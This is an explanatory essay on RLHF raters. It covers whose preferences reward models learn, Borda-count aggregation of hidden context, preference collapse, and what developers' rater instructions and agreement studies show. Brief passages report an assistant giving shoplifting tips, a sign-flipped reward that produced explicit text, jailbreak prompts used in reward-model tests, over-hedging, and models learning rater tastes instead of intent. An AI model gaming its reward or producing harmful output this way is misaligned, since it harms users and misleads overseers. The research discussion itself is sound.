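A now wins 41%. The rater cares as much about the user as before, since the weights are the same, but doubt has pulled his guess about the user toward zero. The guideline is written down, so its influence doesn't shrink. On this model, missing context favours the developer's view whenever the developer has stated it clearly.

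The clicks don't reveal this mixture, because raters who had no guideline and thought the baker was almost indifferent could also produce a 48% split.

If half the raters considered only the user, 40% only the guideline and 10% only their own taste, A would win about 49% of comparisons, close to the result from raters who each weigh all three. A developer could hardly tell from the totals whether individual raters were conflicted or the raters were split into three groups doing different jobs.

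### How training magnifies a small gap

A 48% share sounds like a near tie, and one might expect the finished assistant to give each reply about half the time. Training usually doesn't aim for that. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the model would do if training reached the exact optimum of the usual objective, in which τ sets the penalty for drifting:

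final odds of B over A = starting odds × exp((r(B) − r(A)) / τ)

If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and τ is 0.02, the gap of 0.08 gives odds of exp(4), or about 55 to 1, in favour of B. The gap of 0.38 that came from missing context gives odds of exp(19), or nearly 180 million to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with a gap of 0.1 and a coefficient of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and the odds are about 2.6 × 10⁴³ to 1.

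*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which 51% of raters prefer one response. If training maximizes the score with no penalty, the model gives that response every time, just as it would if the other 49% had not voted. The paper calls this kind of outcome *preference collapse*. A developer can therefore preserve a division of opinion in its data, as Coyne recommends for some roles, and still lose it in the next stage of training.

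The starting model matters too. Suppose it gives A ten times as often as B, perhaps because the people who wrote its example answers were frank. With τ at 0.02, B still ends up ahead by about 5.5 to 1. With τ at 0.05, A stays ahead by about 2 to 1. So the developer can change which reply the baker gets even if no rater changes his mind. Equal starting odds are unusual. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small language models, one response was often far more probable than the other. They suspect this is because the responses differed in length, since each added word makes an exact text less probable.

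These results assume perfect optimization, and real training runs stop earlier. A score gap of 0.08 could also be an accident. A developer relying on clicks about this one pair would need roughly 2,500 of them to distinguish a 48% share clearly from an even split. The reward model has to generalise from other prompts instead, which may again help the guideline. A line favouring encouragement pushes in the same direction on thousands of prompts, giving the reward model many chances to pick it up, while the baker's taste for bluntness appears only in her own words.

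Xiao and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that the assistant reproduces the reward model's proportions. The assistant would then give the baker reply A 48% of the time. This treats the raters' opinions more fairly, and it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41% in their two main experiments. But a baker who wants candour would still get it only about half the time, by chance. She needs a model that can tell what she wants, rather than one that mirrors the raters.

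### When nobody records how the raters differ

The example so far has one kind of rater and two replies. With several kinds of rater and more replies, the reward model has to combine preferences that may have little in common, using a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

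They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks responses by their *Borda count*. In an election with ranked ballots, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals each voter places below her, added up over all voters. For an assistant's response, it is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers that response to a randomly chosen alternative. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the researchers describes it as counting how many alternatives each item beats.

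This rule counts wins and largely ignores how much each win matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that helps students in the United States apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paragraph about the grant takes one unit of value from 80% of students and gives ten units to the other 20%. The average student gains 1.2 units, but the paragraph loses 80% of its comparisons, so training removes it.

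The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response, as careless slips might. Playing down strong preferences can also be a safeguard, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But they also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has, because two populations can make identical choices while differing in how much they care.

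*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. The paper also shows how this method can favour a mediocre option. In its example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium. Short and long summaries have a higher average value than medium ones, yet medium ranks first. With the paper's numbers, medium beats each alternative in only about 50.3% of comparisons, but optimization can then enlarge that lead.

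Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their analysis to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. The Borda ranking put "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third preference of each of the three political groups in the analysis.

The ranking can even depend on which responses the developer chooses to show, with no change in the raters' preferences. In another of their examples, half the raters favour one reply, half favour a second, and a third is nobody's favourite. The second reply has the highest average value, but the first beats the third more often than the second does, by about 57% to 52%. When the third reply's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, the first overtakes the second in the ranking. More data would not fix this, because the ranking rule depends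 on which other replies each reply is compared with.

Hidden context includes the guidelines raters are given. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, with nothing in the combined data to show which instruction each rater had followed. They then tried the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, and the combined model did so for 25.1%. Training on harmlessness alone cut the figure to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

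Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating hidden disagreement. Judging responses by the low end of the range lowered the figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but made the model slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. Other remedies need more information from raters. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can partly correct the ranking just by knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having raters compare three responses instead of two.

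Voters in a Borda election can gain by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in training. A rater who wanted blunter assistants could choose the blunter reply even in pairs where he thought it was worse. Most paid raters have little reason to do this, since they gain nothing from the finished model and may lose work if their choices look odd. Users whose clicks feed the training have more to gain, because they will use the finished model.

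## What developers' documents say raters are asked to do

A few years ago, developers published their raters' instructions in the appendices of research papers. They now publish long accounts of how an assistant should behave, but much less about what they tell raters. The early papers describe obsolete models but are still the best public record of whom raters had to satisfy.

### Summaries, 2019 to 2021

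*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Freelancers chose the best of four summaries at a time. According to their few lines of written instructions, a good summary was useful and accurate and made sense on its own, while a bad one added information that wasn't in the text.

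After 60,000 such choices, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They chose a program's copy of the first three sentences over the human-written summaries slightly more often still.

Ziegler and colleagues had wanted the model to do more than copy, and they offer two explanations for why it didn't. The first is that raters followed OpenAI's instructions, but the instructions were flawed. OpenAI had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked summaries of 30 posts and 30 articles themselves, the copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and 29 articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model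 that had learned to imitate human summaries. The second explanation is that raters took a shortcut, because checking mainly for copying is quick. The researchers concluded that raters were not judging the kind of quality they had wanted the model to learn.

Raters on the same project had no way to stop training when something went wrong. In a different task, they rewarded cheerful continuations of a story and gave very low ratings to anything sexually explicit. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the lower raters scored explicit text, the more of it the model wrote. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the run, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull.

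In its next attempt, OpenAI supervised raters much more closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers say they hired raters because they had limited capacity to do the comparisons themselves. They gave new raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and kept measuring how often raters agreed with them. Raters came to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

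The researchers judged a summary by how well it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. This is a sensible standard, but the Reddit posters had no say in it. They had written the summaries that the model's were compared with, and they presumably knew best what they were trying to say.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed InstructGPT's raters

InstructGPT used requests from real customers, on many more subjects than a researcher could easily judge, but OpenAI still chose its raters largely by comparing them with its own staff. Candidates from Upwork and Scale AI flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' answers matched their own, with a rough cutoff of 75%. The researchers also graded the candidates' written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, with a rough cutoff of 6.

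For legal reasons OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so it also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired some raters from the same vendors without screening them, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters. Screening probably didn't matter much for such a lopsided comparison. It could still matter for a request like the baker's, where sensible people may disagree about which reply is better.

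The instructions changed during the project, and the paper's appendix contains the version used for the final evaluation. It defines a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention, including by answering the question she meant to ask if she worded it badly. The rater should penalise rambling and not assume facts the user didn't give. A truthful response doesn't mislead, and a harmless one doesn't give bad real-world advice, among other things.

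These aims can conflict, so OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. Raters should prefer a less truthful or less harmless response only if it is much more helpful, the difference in truthfulness or harmlessness is slight, and the task does not involve a high-stakes matter such as a loan application or medical advice. If two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user.

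A rater who followed this closely would probably choose reply A for the baker. Reply B doesn't mention the rent until the fourth paragraph, which might count as misleading, and a lease is about as serious as a loan. But the rater would first have to notice that the rent matters.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This test is easy to apply, but it uses the rater's preferences instead of the user's. A rater who hates blunt criticism can follow his instructions and still choose B, even though the baker asked for bluntness.

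### What changed between training and testing

While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same rater could therefore approve a response during data collection and reject it during the evaluation without any change of opinion. The InstructGPT paper includes an example in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model gives a list of tips. The researchers attribute this to the priority they gave helpfulness in training.

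OpenAI at first asked raters to mark responses as potentially harmful, but it dropped the question because answering took too much guesswork about how a customer would use the text. It asked more specific questions instead, such as whether a response denigrates a protected group.

Raters also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for which raters supplied example answers, or about 89%. This overstates the number of separate ideas, because OpenAI often built several examples from one instruction. Customers' prompts became important later, making up about 80% of those used in the comparisons that trained the reward model.

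Raters marked the user's intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. That figure includes only the prompts where raters noticed their own uncertainty. They would not have marked the baker's message as unclear, because a request for blunt feedback looks clear.

### OpenAI's own answer about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues say they trained their model on the raters' preferences and also on their own. They write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled the hard cases in a chat room.

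Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined what it practised on. The paper says that a customer's interests may differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. Raters couldn't see where a response would appear, so they couldn't know which of these interests they were serving. The researchers do not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right people to ask.

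It is a candid answer, and the details of the hiring support it.

Coyne therefore treats InstructGPT's raters mainly as an extension of OpenAI's staff, though he thinks an instruction to judge whether responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whose idea of those words to use. In an anonymous survey, all 19 raters who responded agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But only about half the team responded, and those who did could each have felt sure of the instructions while interpreting them differently.

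### Raters' own definitions at Anthropic

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset.

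Anthropic selected raters for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with its researchers. It began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. It kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that people who write well also judge well.

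These raters judged replies to their own requests, so in a limited sense each was judging as a user. But Anthropic wanted interesting conversations and discouraged repetition, which gave raters a reason to ask for things they didn't need.

The raters' freedom also had limits. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest replies. In a separate task, it asked them to provoke the model into bad behaviour and choose the *more harmful* of two replies. Choosing a reply in that task signalled disapproval, and Anthropic decided how to use those choices. It also discarded every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference.

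### Written rules at DeepMind

DeepMind split the raters' judgement into parts for Sparrow, an assistant that answers factual questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. The researchers wrote them after reading the literature on harms from language models and consulted an in-house lawyer on legal, financial and medical advice.

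In one task, a rater saw one rule, tried to make DeepMind's Sparrow break it, and then reported whether it had. In another, raters chose the best of several replies without reference to a rule. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of answer and used both in reinforcement learning. This separates whether people like a reply from whether the company allows it, which a single rating would mix together.

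One of the rules barred Sparrow from offering financial advice but allowed it to answer general questions about investment. Reply A, which tells the baker not to sign her lease, might break that rule. A rater could prefer Reply A, and correctly believe that the baker would too, but still have to report a violation. His report would reflect the caution of DeepMind and its lawyer.

Sparrow's preference task often had no real user. A model generated candidate messages for both the user and Sparrow, and raters picked the best one for each turn, so they chose both what an imaginary user would ask and which answer that user should get. This makes long conversations easy to produce, but there is no real user who can explain what the questions meant.

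### Working to pass review

How raters are checked affects what they must do to keep their jobs. For the 2019 summaries, Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted raters, using the researchers' written description. Items on which several of them agreed became test questions. Scale mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work and dropped people who did badly on them. Ziegler and colleagues say the test questions were at first impossible to tell apart from the rest.

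Since a freelancer can't tell which items are tests, a few of them can influence all of his answers.

Suppose 5% of items are tests and failing one costs a rater $5 in lost work. He thinks there is a 70% chance that the baker would prefer A, but only a 40% chance that a reviewer would. He also cares about the baker, and choosing the reply she would prefer is worth 10 cents to him. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is simple:

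gain from choosing B, for passing review: 0.05 × $5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 5 cents

gain from choosing A, for pleasing the baker: $0.10 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4 cents

He chooses B. If every rater reasoned this way, B would win every comparison even though they all thought the baker would probably prefer A. If fewer than 4% of items had tests, he would choose A.

Scale's method partly guards against this. An item became a test only if several trusted raters agreed on it, so pairs they disagreed on were excluded. A freelancer could safely follow his own view on such a pair, but he would have to guess that the trusted raters had disagreed, and a nervous freelancer might not risk it.

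Raters can also pass a check without judging well. An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and when most scores clustered around a couple of values, such as 7 and 8, raters could get past the filter with simple strategies.

Other projects had a person check raters' work instead of using a hidden test. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that a second rater often gave the first one detailed feedback, and the first could respond. This is kinder and probably more accurate, since a rater who knows the subject can explain his judgment. But he still has to persuade a reviewer who, like him, has never met the user.

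Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing rather than their choices, so raters had less reason to guess the "right" reply and more reason to write impressive requests. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork because they could pay by the hour there, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

How vendors check raters today is harder to establish. *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that preference data is often subject to complex contracts with data providers. The calibration and discarded batches that Lambert describes suggest that raters are still under pressure to match someone else's standard.

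### Experts and checklists

The professionals who now help OpenAI create training material could check the baker's forecast in a way that most raters can't. But they may also bring strong habits about how to speak to clients.

A rubric, the checklist for a single prompt, moves the decision from the grader to whoever writes the rubric. An invented rubric for the baker gives 5 points for mentioning that the rent would use up her revenue, 3 for advising her not to sign and 2 for recognising the plan's strengths. Reply A earns 8 points and reply B earns 7. If the writer raises the last item from 2 points to 4, B wins by 9 to 8, although the replies are the same and the grader may have applied the rubric correctly both times.

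A rubric written for one prompt can reflect what the user wants if its writer adds an item for following her request to be blunt. This may be the most practical advantage of such a rubric, since a general instruction to be encouraging doesn't account for what a particular person asked for.

### Whom the current policies name

The main public documents today concern the assistant's duties. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a *chain of command*, an order of priority for conflicting instructions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced a 2025 revision, puts the company first, then developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models), then users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar list of principals, the parties on whose behalf the model acts: Anthropic, the operators who build on Claude, and users.

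Neither list includes raters. This isn't necessarily an oversight, because raters give no instructions in chats with the finished assistant. Similarly, a driving examiner's approval affects how people learn to drive, but learners aren't expected to follow the examiner's directions after the test.

OpenAI has described raters as people who apply its rules. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said the company intended to use the first Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on reinforcement learning. The public rules and the raters' instructions were therefore meant to overlap, though the full instructions may well contain more.

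If raters follow the current rules, they should serve the baker fairly well. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, such as tone, which apply unless the user or business asks for something else. The assistant should generally roast a user who asks for it, even though a lower-ranking policy discourages abuse. By the same reasoning, a request for blunt feedback should outweigh a general preference for encouragement, and a rater who chose reply A would satisfy both the user and OpenAI.

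In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should help without first listing ethical questions. A rater who disapproves of smoking is supposed to reward the helpful reply anyway, so that his own views don't affect the help the user gets.

The rules also protect the company. One of the Spec's three opening goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", alongside empowering users and businesses and preventing serious harm. OpenAI separately commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user. This addresses the conflict Christiano imagined, in which an overseer wants Alice to stay on the website, but readers have to trust OpenAI to keep the commitment.

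OpenAI says it has made many changes to the text in response to feedback forms, public criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, including a programme it calls *collective alignment*. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed wording, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Public input is therefore advisory and has no authority in Coyne's sense.

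The rules also keep changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that, among other things, clarifies how an assistant should respond to a false or unsupported premise, such as a baker's belief that her revenue will cover the rent. Raters who compared replies before the update worked from the guidance they had then, so a developer that reuses their choices also reuses the older standard.

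### Between the instruction and the model

Written instructions are better evidence of what a developer wanted than of what raters did. Anthropic told its raters to reward honesty, but they often preferred replies with broken web links. Bai and colleagues say such links are probably among the simplest lies to expose, and that they hadn't expected raters to do much fact-checking. DeepMind gave its raters a tutorial, tested their comprehension and showed them sources for Sparrow's claims, but Glaese and colleagues found that raters still often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

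A model can also learn something different from what raters reward. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, but the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions, giving several possible answers when one was fairly clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded hedging and the reward model picked it up. If so, the model learned an exaggerated form of the instruction that neither the researchers nor the users wanted. This is a plausible guess, but the researchers didn't test it by training a second model without the instruction.

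OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule, teach something that contradicts it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. An assistant that is blunt with the baker might have learned to respect users' requests, or only that raters like bluntness about business plans. If it learned only what raters like, it would be blunt even with a user who asked for gentle feedback on her plan.

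## How far raters, developers and users agree

Two raters choosing between two replies at random would agree half the time, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. In OpenAI's 2019 project on summaries, raters picked the best of four, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports 46% agreement with these raters on Reddit posts, compared with 25% by chance.

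Researchers often correct for guessing with a measure called *kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. When people choose between two equally popular replies, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Chance agreement rises when one answer is much more popular than the others. If two people each call a random 90% of conversations satisfying, they will agree on about 82% of all the conversations, but their kappa will be about 0.

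A percentage also doesn't show where people disagree. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. They would also agree 73% of the time if they all held the same view but each chose against it 16% of the time, through haste or error.

### Raters with one another and with researchers

Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the raters who trained InstructGPT, and among a separate group that OpenAI hired without screening and whose ratings it did not use for training. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier measured how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries, and how often raters agreed with the researchers. Both studies compared pairs of responses, so guessing would give 50% agreement.

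| People compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training raters with one another | Replies to many kinds of prompt | 72.6% (± 1.5) |
| InstructGPT's held-out raters with one another | Replies to many kinds of prompt | 77.3% (± 1.3) |
| Researchers with one another | Summaries | 73% (± 4) |
| Raters with researchers | Summaries | 77% |

The unscreened raters agreed with one another more than the screened ones did, even though OpenAI had screened candidates partly for agreement with its staff. One possible reason is that the groups compared different replies, and people agree more easily when one reply is clearly better.

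The summary raters agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the researchers agreed among themselves. The four-point margin could be due to chance, or raters who had learned a shared standard may have applied it more consistently than the people who wrote it. The summary figures are probably a little high because they exclude pairs on which someone was indifferent.

Stiennon and colleagues describe a hard case in which raters compared two summaries of a woman's post. She dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary covered both the dress and her troubles with the bridal party, but attributed doubts to her that she hadn't quite expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and giving offence. Four raters chose the broader summary and three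 chose the accurate one. The woman could have told them which was closer to what she meant, but she wasn't asked.

OpenAI also tested whether its reward model had learned the habits of particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, and had it predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of new choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the left-out group. The small drop suggests that the reward model mostly learned tastes the raters shared. But the raters all came through the same hiring process and worked for the same researchers, so the test can't show how far other people share those tastes.

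### Why agreement among raters doesn't settle the matter

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters "are not the users who generated the prompts", and that a rater may misread what a user intended. High agreement among raters doesn't rule this out, since they may all misread the user in the same way.

Suppose raters choose between two responses to each request, and each rater picks the group's usual choice 84% of the time. Two raters then agree 73% of the time, whatever users prefer. If users always prefer the usual choice, a rater's pick matches the user's 84% of the time. The match falls to 67% if users prefer the usual choice for three quarters of requests, and to 50%, the same as guessing, if they prefer it for only half.

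In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) recruited 51 users at a university to bring their own questions to a chat-based search assistant. Another 25 people played the AI, looking things up and typing the answers. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user graded every answer and the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Nine outside raters, working in groups of three, then read conversations and graded them as they thought the user would.

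The median of the three raters' grades matched the user's grade exactly in 33% of conversations and 39% of single turns. Guessing would give 20% if all five grades were equally common, and more if they weren't. Much of the mismatch was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". Merging those two grades raised agreement to 62% for conversations and 68% for turns.

Chu and colleagues then tried to get the raters to agree. Raters who disagreed reconsidered their grades alone, then saw one another's grades, and finally met to talk. Agreement among the raters, measured by kappa, rose from slightly below zero to 0.96, which is nearly perfect. But their exact agreement with the user rose only from 33% to 35%.

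Raters' agreement was more informative about the user's grade when they reached it independently. When all three raters gave a conversation the same grade before any discussion, the user also gave that grade 62% of the time. When two raters agreed and one differed, the user agreed with the pair 48% of the time and with the third rater 37% of the time. A developer who has raters confer, or coaches them toward one standard, may therefore lose disagreements that would have warned that the user might see things differently.

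The raters were better at ranking conversations than at grading them. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the raters put them in the same order as the user 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Ranking is closer to what RLHF requires, although an RLHF rater compares two replies to the same message, while these raters compared whole conversations about different things.

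When raters and users disagreed most, the raters tended to miss the user's dissatisfaction. They differed by at least two grades in 33 conversations, and the user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Eight of these 29 users said the answers were too short, three said they were too long, and two complained that the agent was slow, which is hard to notice when reading a transcript afterwards. Another eight gave no reason.

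### Judging on someone else's behalf

Whether the baker hopes for candour or comfort depends partly on her feelings, and outsiders are not very good at reading feelings from text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Six raters then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

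The raters' majority labels matched the authors' with kappas between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion. Averaged over the emotions, raters from the author's own group caught 29% of what authors reported, and raters from other groups caught 24%. Five language models caught 50%, and the proportion of wrong emotions among those they named was no higher than the raters'. Hiring raters who resemble the users therefore seems to help only a little. Authors can misjudge what their own posts express, but an assistant that is supposed to serve them has no better standard than their labels.

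A third study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024), showed crowdworkers profiles of people who had answered American opinion surveys, rather than anything those people had written, and asked them to guess which of two answers each person had given. The majority of three crowdworkers was right on 190 of 300 questions, or 63%, where random guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 187 right. An ordinary rater, by contrast, sees the baker's message but usually knows nothing about who she is.

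None of these studies directly tests agreement in RLHF by comparing how a paid rater and a user judge the same two AI replies to the user's message. Published measurements of this kind seem scarce, even in 2025 and 2026. The gap is surprising because the test would be fairly cheap and the whole method depends on how far raters and users agree.

The nearest substitute uses PRISM, a dataset of first-party judgements in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries held more than 8,000 conversations with language models and scored the replies to their own prompts. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 a participant's profile and two replies, and it picked the one the participant preferred 73% of the time. GPT-4 also scored its certainty out of 100, and it was right about 90% of the time in the roughly 120 of 1,000 cases where that score was 80 or more.

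The profile contributed very little to this result. When Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the least informative item from each profile, it still scored about 73%. It was probably judging which reply most people would like, and on most prompts the participant agreed with most people. If hired raters do about as well, they will serve users adequately where tastes are shared. The remaining 27% would include many requests where a user's preferences are unusual, and some where the participant chose more or less at random.

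### Taste, error or no preference at all

When raters disagree, developers have often treated the minority as mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, with three to five. Even excluding cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, raters favoured different replies in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

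The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and could assign more than one cause to each pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one reply had 356 words while the other had 53. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt was vague and each reply answered a reasonable reading of it. Formatting was another common cause. Factual errors and similar faults contributed to only 14% and 24% of the disagreements, respectively.

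The person buying the necklace could settle most of this, because she knows whether she wanted a quick answer. Likewise, the person who typed a vague prompt knows what they meant. Raters therefore seem to disagree most about things the user knows and they don't. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and they agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples separately (a kappa of about 0.6).

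Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they favoured one reply about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. This happened even when the training data included every rater's choice instead of just the majority's. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, a model trained on majority votes still gave the reply it scored higher a 66% chance of being preferred. A model trained to predict a spread of scores was better at identifying pairs that divided raters.

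Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of it comes from people who have no preference. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a *non-attitude*. They distinguish it from a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important then, and which might be different tomorrow.

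One way to tell settled tastes from inconsistent scoring is to ask the same person twice. PRISM allows this because some participants happened to send the same or nearly the same prompt more than once. It contains 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same participant scored both. In 136 of those pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant typed "Hello", got the same friendly greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

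In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, reply and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, mostly because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. They classed 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the same neutral reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate inconsistency but can't be used to estimate how common it is. A score may also depend on which other replies were on the screen.

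The result affects any comparison between raters and users, because a user's inconsistency limits how often anyone else can match her choices. If she repeats her choice 80% of the time, even a rater who knew which answer she usually prefers would match any one choice only about 89% of the time. Some of the gap between first-party and third-party judgements therefore comes from the user's inconsistency rather than the third party's mistakes.

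### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a version with different technical wording.

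The inconsistency was systematic, so averaging the ratings would not remove it. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and the other traits they tested were poor predictors of inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen applicants.

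The 18.6% figure comes from judgements of whether a *request* is harmful, and it may not apply to choices between two replies. It also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. An assistant trained on the filtered ratings would probably refuse more often. The filter would change whose judgement the assistant learned from, though a developer might regard it as routine data cleaning.

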